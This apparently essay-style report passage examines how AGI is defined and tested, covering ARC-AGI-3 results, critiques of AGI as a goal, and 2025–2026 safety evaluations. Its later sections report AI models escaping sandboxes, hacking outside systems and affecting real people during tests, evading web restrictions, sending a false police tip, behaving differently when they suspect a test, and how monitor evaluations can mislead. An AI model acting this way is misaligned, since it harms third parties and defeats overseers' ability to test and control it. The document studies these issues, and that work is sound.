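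People disagree about which column to believe. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the higher score to the setup. The foundation had given good reason for suspicion in March. In one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% with software that researchers had built for a few of the public games, but in another it scored 0% either way. The software had supplied a strategy that worked only in some games.

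OpenAI's setup, by contrast, contains no advice about the games. It only preserves the model's reasoning and condenses the record when it gets long. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), these two settings also tripled the score of GPT-5.6, an earlier model. Developers can switch them on for other work too, so the right-hand column is probably the better guide to what customers can do with Astra. The standard setup is better for comparing models from different companies under the same conditions.

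Preparation for the test can matter as much as the setup. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built for the ARC Prize contest on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a free Chinese model. It ran on a single graphics card and scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard, higher than either Astra model on the standard setup. The scores aren't strictly comparable because the contest uses a separate set of games, and the higher score doesn't show that Frieder's system is more general than Astra. The foundation excludes purpose-built systems from its main leaderboard because it wants to measure the intelligence of the model, not that of the engineers who prepared it.

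### What passing the test settles

Under the foundation's definition, failure is more informative than success. An AGI could learn any skill as efficiently as people do, so if a system can't quickly learn even one kind of game that people can, it isn't AGI. Success on 55 private games doesn't prove that a system is AGI, because "any skill" also includes comforting a frightened patient and repairing a boiler. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls the result impressive but no proof of AGI, and expects Astra to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

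Passing does remove one argument that a system falls short of AGI. The April 2026 version of the foundation's paper argued that the latest models were not AGI partly because they showed little ability to cope with unfamiliar domains. By September, Astra was learning unfamiliar games with fewer actions than most people. Sceptics can still point to other weaknesses, but they would need better evidence to keep citing this one.

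A pass also counts for less if a model has seen similar material in training. The foundation thinks this happened with its two earlier tests. While solving one of their puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 correctly referred to the colours that ARC uses for each number, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colour code. The foundation therefore deliberately made the private games in ARC-AGI-3 unlike the public ones.

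The foundation never intended any single version of the series to be the final test of AGI. The series measures the remaining gap between AI and people, which the foundation calls a moving target that requires new tests as models improve. Changing the tests is sensible for researchers, who learn something each time a model catches up, but it would be awkward in a contract or a law, where the parties need to know in advance what will count as AGI.

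### Generality depends on the tasks

Both the choice of games and the weights in Legg and Hutter's formula reflect decisions about which tasks matter. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, tries to prove that nobody can avoid such decisions. The January 2026 paper writes the claim that a system *A* is AGI as

AGI(*A* | T, μ, Π, B)

where T is a set of tasks, μ is how often each occurs, Π is the way of scoring performance and B is a budget of time, computing power and other resources. (μ no longer stands for an environment.) Without these four, Majumdar argues, a claim that something is AGI is undefined instead of false.

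Any system that does well on one task and badly on another will pass if μ consists entirely of the first task and fail if μ consists entirely of the second. The system is the same in both cases, so being general can't be a property of the system alone. Real mixtures of tasks are less extreme, but μ is essentially an operational profile, and the example of drafting letters and answering dose questions showed how much a realistic change in it can matter.

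Majumdar also argues that an "arbitrarily small" change in the tasks can make a general system stop being general, but this is true only of a system that barely passes. Suppose a system fails on 1% of tasks and the definition allows 5%. If a task that the system always fails replaces a share *x* of the tasks, the failure rate becomes 0.01 × (1 − *x*) + *x*, which goes above 5% only when *x* is more than about 4%. A developer can therefore protect a claim against modest changes in use by leaving a margin.

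### A theorem about every system, and a test of one

Majumdar's other main result is that no program can correctly determine, for every system, whether that system is AGI for the stated tasks by reading its code. The proof uses Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about what programs can find out about other programs.

The idea behind it is as follows.

1. Take any program P, and suppose somebody wants to know whether P will ever finish running.
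2. Build a system that first runs P and then, if P finishes, behaves exactly like a known AGI.
3. This system is AGI if P finishes. If P runs forever, the system never does anything, so it isn't.
4. A perfect certifier could therefore tell whether any program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that.

The theorem rules out a method that is right about all possible systems, including ones designed to defeat it. Testers of Astra need a correct answer only about Astra, and the theorem doesn't rule that out. Similarly, no program can determine, for every program, whether it will finish, but anyone can see that a program that only prints the numbers from 1 to 10 will finish.

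Testers can also accept less than certainty. Majumdar's certifier must never be wrong, but a statistical test may be wrong 5% of the time and still be useful. One example is a run of 30,000 representative tasks without a failure. Testers can run it without reading the system's code or knowing whether the system meets anyone's definition of AGI.

The budget in Majumdar's own definition weakens the theorem further. If a system must answer within an hour, testers can wait an hour and see whether it has answered. The system in step 2 would miss the deadline whenever P took too long. Testing a finite list of tasks with deadlines is possible in principle, though it might take far more resources than testers have.

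Majumdar makes the more modest point that a guarantee about average behaviour must specify the tasks, which supports Khlaaf's demand for a stated use. That point doesn't apply to the argument from inability, because that argument covers every possible request, however rare.

### Why a high score names no hazard

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish AGI from dangerous AI. They define "Pandemic AI", which can create new pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, and "Cyberwarfare AI", which can carry out sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure. They say either could arrive before or after AGI. A system might be able to attack a power grid while scoring zero on hearing and memory, so a low total score would not rule out that danger. A capability threshold for hacking is a much more informative measure of it.

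A model can also score higher on ability and be less safe. On the day ARC Prize published Astra's results, Marcus wrote that the model seemed harder to monitor than earlier ones but easier to align. Neither property affects the number of moves Astra needs to finish a game. Morris and colleagues considered risk using a separate scale of how much autonomy people give a system, because the same model can be a tool in one setting and an independent agent in another.

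Majumdar's definition of AGI includes safety. A system counts as AGI only if it breaks a stated set of constraints on no more than a small share of tasks. The formula has a symbol for the constraints, but someone still has to write them. For a hospital, they would include the largest safe dose of each drug for a patient. The definition would also exclude a machine that could do every job people do but broke the constraints too often, although excluding it would not make it any less dangerous.

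## The case for dropping AGI as a goal

Even if researchers could measure AGI perfectly, it might not be worth building. A team could score every system on Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities and still not be able to say why anyone should want a machine that scores 100%. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025), presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, opposes making AGI the single aim that guides the field. It describes six "traps" that lead researchers to choose poor goals, and argues that talk of AGI makes all six worse. Three of the traps affect testing directly.

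### The illusion of consensus

People who use the same word can seem to share a goal when they don't. In January 2025, Masayoshi Son, the head of the investment company SoftBank, told President Trump at the White House to expect AGI within his term. In an interview for Hendrix's *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?* (2025), Margaret Mitchell, one of the sixteen, wondered what listeners thought Son meant.

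Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to ignoring disagreement about what a term means, but not to using disputed terms. People also disagree about what privacy means, and some scholars think this is useful because it lets the idea adapt as technology changes. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues credit Morris and colleagues with openly examining the competing definitions of AGI instead of ignoring the disagreement.

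This trap matters most after a test is over, because someone who reads that "AGI passed its safety tests" may imagine a very different machine from the one the testers examined.

### Bad science from unclear goals

Researchers who don't specify what they are looking for can too easily claim to have found it. In one of the paper's examples, researchers built a model that could link particular objects with their wider visual context, and took this as evidence of "imagination". They hadn't shown that this ability had much to do with human imagination. Their test had poor construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure.

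AI researchers also confuse engineering with science. Eryk Salvaggio, another of the sixteen, explained to Hendrix that an engineer may only need to know whether a program works, while a scientist also wants to know whether it works for the predicted reason. He complained that people take a model's success as proof of whatever theory they already had about it.

People also confuse exploring, which gives researchers new ideas, with confirming, which tests an idea they already have. Suppose a laboratory compares a new model with an old one on 20 unrelated tests, each with a 5% chance of showing an improvement by luck alone. If it chooses one test in advance, it has a 5% chance of reporting a false improvement. If it runs all 20 and reports any improvements it finds, the chance of at least one false improvement is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64). A goal as broad as AGI encourages this mistake, because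 an improvement on any of the tests could count as progress.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues write in their conference slides that people who can't define their target can't design proper studies or ways of measuring it. This is a fair criticism of studies that claim to measure progress towards an undefined AGI, but not of tests for a named capability.

Borhane Blili-Hamelin also told Hendrix that every problem in this part of the paper exists independently of AGI. The paper's sixteen authors give arguments and examples to support their claim that AGI makes the problems worse, but they don't compare AGI research with other AI research. Dropping the goal might therefore improve the science less than they hope.

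### Generality debt

Programmers take on "technical debt" when they use a shortcut that creates more work later. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues use the term "generality debt" for a similar shortcut, in which developers rely on a system's flexibility to put off deciding what it should do.

The paper lists eight meanings of "general", including able to do a wide range of tasks, able to handle a wide range of data, and able to succeed on material that wasn't in the training data. A model that accepts text, pictures and sound but can only translate is general in the data it handles but narrow in the tasks it can do.

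Mitchell sees the same shortcut in how developers choose training data. They gather newspapers, blog posts, fan fiction and pictures of cats, and call the collection general instead of examining it. As a result, she says, nobody can reasonably predict how the model will behave. Similarly, "holistic" benchmarks, which are presented as measuring a model's overall ability, tend to be collections of unrelated tasks. Each task may be tested well, but the collection may still miss the abilities that users need.

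Debt is a good comparison because borrowing is sometimes sensible. A company can build a general model first and leave decisions about each use until later, much as McDermid and colleagues suggest. But its customers have to settle the debt the company takes on. A hospital that buys the model must define the use, identify the hazards and set the pass mark, although it knows less about the model than the company does. If the hospital doesn't do this work either, its patients bear the risk. This is a good reason to build the well-scoped systems that Gebru and Torres recommend, even if AGI can be tested.

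### Values in the definitions

The other three traps concern who chooses the goals and why. In the "goal lottery", researchers adopt a goal because of luck or money. For example, they neglected deep learning, the method behind today's AI models, for decades. It revived in the 2010s partly because suitable chips had become widely available. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues worry that ARC-AGI makes this problem worse by rewarding high scores with publicity. They also argue that the field excludes affected communities and other disciplines from its decisions, and that researchers present goals as purely technical when they depend on political or ethical choices.

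In "Unsocial Intelligence", three of the sixteen had already made the point about political and ethical choices. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe intelligence as a "thick" concept, meaning that calling something intelligent, like calling it healthy, both describes and evaluates it. OpenAI's charter, for example, defines AGI by "economically valuable work", which assumes that other work is less valuable. Under that definition, doing a paid nurse's job counts towards AGI, but helping someone look after a dying parent at home does not, even if the tasks are the same.

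A measurement can be useful even if it depends on a value judgement. The limit for bicycle helmets, for example, depends on how much risk of head injury somebody decided was acceptable. The three researchers don't see values in definitions as a flaw either, but they want people to discuss them openly. They doubt that publishing the choices is enough, because most people lack the expertise to propose an alternative. So they want the people AI affects to take part in the decisions, for instance through elected representatives or citizens' assemblies.

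### The recommendations and the opposing view

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers describe their goals in highly specific language, that the field pursue many goals in many ways, and that more people help choose those goals. They would divide computing power more evenly among different approaches instead of using most of it on AGI. Mitchell offered a practical version of the first recommendation, saying that policymakers should decide what the technology ought to be useful for and what somebody has to demonstrate for each use. Khlaaf wants something similar before anyone calls a system safe.

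Many researchers seem sympathetic to dropping AGI as a goal. In a poll by the AAAI, an association of AI researchers, 77% preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits to pursuing AGI directly, according to Tech Policy Press' *Most researchers do not believe AGI is imminent*. But the two goals are compatible, and Google DeepMind's researchers would probably say they are pursuing both.

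The sixteen researchers also respond to the view that AGI is a good goal and only needs a better definition. They consider the levels of AGI proposed by Morris and colleagues a serious attempt at a better definition, partly because the levels can be linked to specific risks. They admit that they can't rule out a version of AGI that avoids the traps, but give three reasons for dropping AGI as a goal anyway.

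1. People often adopt AGI as a goal because they want one vision for the whole field, which conflicts with having many specific goals.
2. The words "general" and "intelligence" have associations that encourage hype, however carefully researchers define AGI.
3. Grand goals distract researchers from what people need. If the field must have a single goal, it should be to support and benefit human beings.

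The goal of benefiting human beings fares poorly by the authors' own standard because it is even less specific than AGI. OpenAI's charter already promises AGI that "benefits all of humanity". The authors' point about hype is their most convincing, because a better definition of AGI would not stop the hype. Most people who heard in September 2026 that AGI had arrived probably didn't check the claim against Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities.

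### AGI as a milestone

Narayanan and Kapoor think that reaching AGI would not be an event anyone could act on. In *AGI is not a milestone* (AI Snake Oil, May 2025), they contrast it with the atomic bomb. Nobody could doubt that the bomb had exploded, and it immediately affected the world. They expect neither to be true of AGI. Electricity and computers took decades to change the economy because businesses had to develop new products, train staff and reorganise their work. If AI follows the same path, a company's announcement that it has built AGI gives businesses, governments and safety researchers no reason to change their plans.

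They also argue that nobody can test OpenAI's definition in a laboratory. Whether AI outperforms a medical researcher depends partly on whether society allows it to run large experiments on people. The definition therefore describes the world as well as the machine, and they call testing the machine alone a "category error". Testers can use definitions based on benchmark scores, but these encourage developers to raise the scores without making their systems more useful.

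Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a system's capability, or how well it can do specified tasks, from its power, or its ability to change its surroundings. They argue that people can limit an AI system's power however capable it becomes. A model that is good at finding software flaws can do little damage if it has no internet access and a person approves each of its actions. But a model's capability can help it gain power, as when OpenAI's agents escaped and hacked Hugging Face.

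AI has also advanced faster than the two expected. In November 2025, they and a group of forecasters who expect much faster progress set out their shared views in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Both groups expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. If mathematics counts as science, OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem proved them wrong more than two years before that date.

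Narayanan and Kapoor also accepted in that piece that "strong AGI" would not be a normal technology if it arrived within a decade. By strong AGI they meant AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best people. They doubt that anyone could build it in a laboratory, because they think it would have to learn from the real world. Their argument is a good reason to ignore a company's announcement of AGI, but it doesn't rule out that an AI system could be a turning point.

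### Specialists that learn quickly

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, reject AGI as a goal because they think that even people aren't general. The authors include Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning. Many people consider Magnus Carlsen the greatest chess player of all time, but computers play much better, so the authors conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards. They think that evolution made people good at the tasks that mattered for survival, and that people don't notice how much else they can't do.

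Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objects that the brain could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. The four answer that real people have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny share of possible problems.

They judge definitions of AGI by three criteria, and find that each of the main ones fails at least one.

| Criterion | A definition that fails | Their reason |
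|---|---|---|
| Somebody could achieve it | Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence | No system with finite resources can do well in every environment a computer could simulate |
| It is consistent | Hendrycks and colleagues' well-educated adult | It claims to be general, but human abilities aren't |
| People can measure progress towards it | OpenAI's charter | Testers would have to cover an ever-growing set of tasks |

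Their alternative is "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", meaning AI that can learn to beat people at anything they can do, and can also learn useful tasks they can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns. They expect this to require specialised systems, such as one AI for folding proteins and another for folding laundry, because a system that divides its resources among unrelated tasks will usually do each one less well.

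Specialised systems would be easier to test, since a tester could check the protein system on proteins. Adaptable systems could be harder to test than an AGI with fixed abilities, because a system that keeps learning after its release could gain a dangerous ability once testing has ended. The faster it learns, the less time anyone has to notice. Goldfeder and colleagues also don't define "useful". They leave others to choose between economic value, social agreement and other standards, so their goal depends on the same kind of value judgement as definitions of AGI.

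### General systems without the word

Companies can go on building general systems even if researchers stop calling them AGI. The philosopher Shannon Vallor compares general intelligence to phlogiston, a nonexistent substance that chemists once believed burning materials released. 4gravitons' *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* (2025) accepts much of this as a point about science, but defends AGI as the name of a product. "Word processor" isn't a scientific category either, but people know what it means. Word processors transformed office work without doing everything a 1960s secretary did. AGI could similarly mean a machine that does enough intellectual tasks well enough for people to use it instead of hiring someone.

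Such a machine would need testing whatever it was called. Toner thinks "AGI" stopped being useful when ChatGPT appeared in 2022, because ChatGPT was already general in a way that earlier AI was not. But people kept the term and added a new one, "general-purpose AI".

OpenAI and Microsoft dropped AGI from their contract after years of trying to make it precise enough to use. Willison (2026) traces the changes in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. In 2019, OpenAI agreed to license its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, whose rights would end when AGI arrived. The companies later defined its arrival by profits, and in October 2025 they agreed that independent experts would check any announcement of AGI. In April 2026, about four months before it launched Astra, OpenAI announced that its payments to Microsoft would be "independent of OpenAI's technology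 progress" and that Microsoft could use OpenAI's models until 2032 (OpenAI, 2026).

Changing the vocabulary can still help if the new terms are easier to check. Toner suggests that people name the specific development they expect to transform the world, such as AI that does all AI research without people, or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. Testers could then look for the abilities each would require, much as they do for capability thresholds.

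The critics can also reply that they want to change the goal as well as the word. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues acknowledge that companies have far more computing power than academic researchers, and so a large advantage in setting the field's goals. Still, the goal matters because it affects which tests a company runs. Suppose two companies have the same model. One wants to build AGI, so it tests the model on unfamiliar games and expert exams. The other wants to help clinics, so it pays pharmacists to check 30,000 of the model's answers about drug doses. Only the second company will learn how often the model recommends a fatal dose.

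## What tests of general systems have caught and missed

Government institutes, independent evaluators and the companies that build the most capable models tested those models for hazards throughout 2025 and 2026. If Gebru and Torres are right that nobody can design appropriate tests for a system without a stated use, the results should do little to help judge whether a model is safe, whereas if Shah and colleagues are right, the results should at least reveal particular dangerous abilities and tendencies.

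### A fault that testers could measure

Companies often run AI agents inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks the agent can reach. Sandboxes sometimes have holes. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic built to find out what its Claude models do when they come across a hole. The model gets a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and something outside the sandbox would help it finish. Testers record whether the model reaches outside and whether it then misbehaves.

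Recent Claude models reached outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases, but went on to misbehave far less often than earlier models. In tests of this kind, Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, used files or credentials (such as passwords) from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios. The rate was 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026).

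Testers would have needed only a few dozen scenarios per model to detect the fall from 39%. But they would need about 120,000 per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference as small as the one between 3.1% and 3.3%, at the usual 5% significance level.

The test also helped Anthropic reduce the hazard. O'Rahilly and Kaviani tried several simple precautions, including telling the model what the sandbox was and which rules applied, and these reduced how often models reached outside the sandbox by up to 96%. This supports both sides, since testers could measure the hazard without a stated use, and one of the precautions was to state the limits.

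Siren's scenarios are designed to tempt agents, so its 3.1% rate doesn't measure how often customers will meet the problem in ordinary work. A bank that wants to estimate that needs to know how often its own agents will come across a hole in a sandbox.

### How long a task a model can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks the growth of general ability with a measure it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Its researchers timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's "50% time horizon" is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. For example, a model that finishes nearly all ten-minute tasks, half of the one-hour tasks and hardly any eight-hour tasks has a time horizon of one hour.

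The best public models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* reported that the best public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. It estimated that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold each year. Under METR's older estimate of seven months, they would grow about 3.3-fold each year. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary from early 2026, had reported the faster pace and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, but it had not slowed by November 2026.

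A 50% success rate is a poor standard for clinical use, where getting half of all prescriptions wrong would be unacceptable. It is more useful for assessing danger, because an attacker can try again after a failure. The measure therefore suits the safety researchers' purpose much better than Khlaaf's.

Even for that purpose, the tests are becoming too easy. In June 2026, before Anthropic released Mythos 5, METR (2026) gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper limit to its abilities. Mythos 5 completed some tasks that no public model METR had evaluated could do. METR could not establish a limit, and said it would need more hard tasks to find one by testing alone.

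That is a serious problem for the argument from inability, which needs such a limit. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It had seen the model misread subtle instructions and choose poor measures of success, and it also relied on past trends and information from Anthropic. The judgement was reasonable, but the results from the 38 tasks were not enough to establish it alone.

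### Incidents during testing

In the summer of 2026, some tests harmed people and organisations that had nothing to do with them.

| Disclosed | Models | What happened | How the models reached real systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | Several OpenAI models | Got into the systems that run Hugging Face | Exploited a previously unknown flaw in an isolated test environment |
| 30 July and 9 September | Several Claude models, in four incidents | Got into outside organisations' systems without permission | A test environment was open to the internet by mistake |
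| 4 August | Claude Mythos 5, tested by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Took actions beyond the test that affected real people and organisations | AISI had deliberately allowed internet access |
| 9 October | Several Claude models | Worked around restrictions on real websites | The tasks needed the live internet |

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts from old tests, which are logs of what a model did in each run, and found three incidents of its own. It published them in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. The search missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Staff came across that set in August and found a fourth incident in it, which had happened seven months earlier.

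Anthropic next searched 481 million transcripts. An automated filter flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. The search found all four known incidents again and no others as severe. This is limited evidence that the search would catch other such incidents, because a search that catches only half of them would still find all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06). It could have missed some, so testers may not know what happened in a test even when they have a complete record of it.

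In all four incidents, Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access. Anyone reading the transcripts therefore has to decide whether the model believed this or was indifferent to the harm.

AISI's incident is harder to excuse. AISI, a British government body, had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 11% to 35%. Both AISI and Anthropic had turned off the model's safeguards against hacking, as is usual in such tests, so customers would not have used the model in this form.

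The October cases did less damage but matter more for ordinary users, because they came up in everyday work such as web searches, scientific analysis and filling in forms. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four kinds: using a basic software flaw to run commands on someone else's server, submitting a sensitive form, reaching data behind a fee or an access token, and evading the limits of a web tool. Anthropic considers their real-world impact minimal. Testing only hacking tasks would have missed the case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent an invented tip to a police page about unsolved murders.

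Anthropic thinks clearer tasks might have prevented some of these failures, according to Park's Korean summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026). The tasks could have specified the target, the permitted actions and the limits of the network. That comes close to defining an operational design domain, and it is the best evidence from 2026 for the critics' view. Park also reports Anthropic's caution that people give models unclear tasks every day, so the company also has to train and monitor the models to behave well without precise instructions.

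### Models that suspect a test

A test of behaviour is useful only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. A model with evaluation awareness, meaning that it recognises or suspects it is being tested, may behave differently. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that when the institute tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

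Anthropic's figure for the same model is 43%, but it measures something different. Anthropic's staff used tools that read a model's internal activity, and counted the transcripts in which the model's suspicion that it was being tested seemed to influence a particular choice. A model can have that suspicion without changing its behavior, which may be why Anthropic's number is so much lower than AISI's. The share had been 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026).

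cheema complains that Anthropic barely estimates how the suspicion changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. A simple calculation shows why that matters. Suppose a model misbehaves in 3% of test scenarios and suspects a test in 96% of them.

- If suspicion makes no difference, the model misbehaves 3% of the time in real use too.
- If it always behaves well when it suspects a test, all the misbehaviour comes from the other 4% of scenarios. It then misbehaves in three-quarters of the cases where it suspects nothing (0.03 ÷ 0.04 = 0.75).
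- If it misbehaves only when it suspects a test, because it thinks nothing is at stake, it never misbehaves when it believes the situation is real.

Given the same result, the rate in real use could be zero, 3% or 75%. With the lower figure of 43%, the worst case falls to about 5% (0.03 ÷ 0.57), so it is worth finding out how often the suspicion affects what the model does.

AISI's incident suggests that the third possibility is not reassuring, because a model that misbehaves only when it thinks nothing is at stake is dangerous if it is often wrong about that. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the original test as a simulation and ran the model in it again. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, but its reasons were invalid, and in the original test the people were real.

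The model may not have sincerely mistaken the situation for a simulation, because it frequently attacked in situations where, when researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar but weaker results in other companies' models. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation, because otherwise a developer could dismiss almost any bad result as playacting.

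Testers often learn what a model suspects by reading the reasoning it writes down before acting, but this method is becoming less reliable. AISI reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. AISI had predicted in May that oversight would get harder, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that some of the properties oversight depends on were weakening faster than expected. If the trend continues, a drop in the number of models recorded as suspicious could mean that models suspect less, or only that they write down less of what they suspect.

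### Tests that measure something else

A test with poor construct validity can also mislead, even when the model does not detect that it is being tested. AISI found an example in tests of monitors, AI models that watch an agent's actions and flag harmful ones. Before a release, developers have no real examples of the agent causing harm, so they make up transcripts of harmful actions and count how many the monitor misses. They have reported such results for GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4, among others.

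In *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), the institute's researchers tested one monitor, changing only how they made up the harmful transcripts. The monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on the method. A developer could in good faith choose transcripts that are easier to catch and publish a miss rate that is correct but nearly useless. AISI says that showing invented attacks resemble real ones is an unsolved problem.

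Tests of hacking ability have a milder version of this weakness. Anthropic measured how many of 1,829 published software vulnerabilities its models could find again. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, found 81.3%, so Mythos, the newer model, missed little more than half as many. But the flaws were already public, so Gebru's objection to testing a model on its training data applies. Finding flaws that nobody has reported is better evidence. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled its predecessor's results in searches of Firefox's code. Here, both kinds of evidence indicate that hacking ability is growing.

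The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 describes the wider problem as an "evaluation gap", meaning that results from pre-release tests do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world. Test conditions differ from real ones, and models now distinguish between the two more often. The report still recommends testing. The gap limits what a company can conclude from a good result, but it matters much less for a bad one, because a model that attacked real people in a test can do so, however artificial the task was.

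### An outside check on a safety case

Anthropic combines results like these into something like a safety case. The August 2026 edition of its *Risk Report* bases its argument about misaligned models on eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting unnoticed, that unknown misalignment is unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. The company concluded that the risk was low, but listed as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

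In October, three METR researchers reviewed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

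Their confidence therefore depends on the models being too weak to cause a catastrophe, at a time when METR is having trouble finding the limits of what models can do with its own tests. If abilities keep growing at anything like the recent rate, the models will no longer be too weak, and the argument for safety will have to rest on safeguards and evidence of alignment, which METR doesn't think are strong enough yet to support it.

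The review was also fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. A few weeks later METR reviewed another part of the report, on AI that automates research, with much more access, including extensive private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Two well-informed groups could thus disagree about whether the same models had crossed a threshold.

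### Why some agents may be impossible to test safely

Some researchers think better tests won't solve the problem for the most capable agents. Cohen, Kolt, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue this about long-term planning agents in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, an article in *Science*. These are AI systems that make plans and prefer the one they expect to best serve a given goal over a long period.

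Suppose an agent's goal is to get as much reward as possible, and people control the reward. They might withhold it one day, so a sufficiently capable agent has a reason to take control of it from them. To find out whether it would, testers must give it an opportunity. A real opportunity makes the test dangerous. If the opportunity is fake and the agent can tell, it will behave well and wait for a real one, so the test is uninformative. Cohen and colleagues conclude that governments should prohibit developers from building sufficiently capable agents of this kind, instead of relying on tests to find the safe ones.

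The argument also applies to an agent with a precise definition, a written goal and a single stated use, such as running a warehouse, so vagueness is not the cause of the problem. Khlaaf's remedy would not make the test reliable, because the agent would still have a reason to mislead whoever runs the test.

The agent also does not have to be certain that it is in a test to behave well. If it would lose 99 times as much by failing a test as it would gain by escaping, it will behave well whenever it thinks there is more than a 1% chance that the opportunity to escape is fake. Testers would have to make it almost certain that the opportunity is real.

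The summer's incidents seem to show both halves of the dilemma. AISI's test used the real internet, and it was informative but did harm. Siren's weakened sandboxes are much safer, but Mythos 5.2, which did very well in tests of this kind, is also more likely than other recent Claude models to say it suspects it is being tested.

The models of 2026 do not behave like the agents in the argument, though. An agent waiting for an opportunity would have behaved well in AISI's test, especially if it suspected it was being tested. Mythos 5 misbehaved anyway, and most of the October cases look like attempts to finish an assigned task by whatever means worked. Tests can catch this kind of carelessness. The argument of Cohen and colleagues applies to later systems that plan further ahead, where a clean test result may not show that the system is safe.

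### What caused each failure

The failures have different causes, and some have more than one.

| Failure | Main cause | Who had warned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty over whether Anthropic's models had crossed a threshold for automated research | Possibly a loosely defined concept | Khlaaf, about AGI |
| Claude worked around restrictions in everyday web tasks | Partly an unstated use | Gebru and Torres; Khlaaf |
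| A monitor's miss rate ranged from 0.2% to 23% | A test that measured the wrong thing | Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, about AI research in general |
| 38 hard tasks could not establish a limit for Mythos 5 | A test that was too easy for its purpose | Shah and colleagues, who expected inability arguments to stop working |
| Nobody knows how far suspicion of a test improved Mythos 5.2's results | A model that recognises the test | Cohen and colleagues; Shah and colleagues |
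| Models got from test environments into real systems | Weak or faulty containment | Cohen and colleagues, for much more capable agents |

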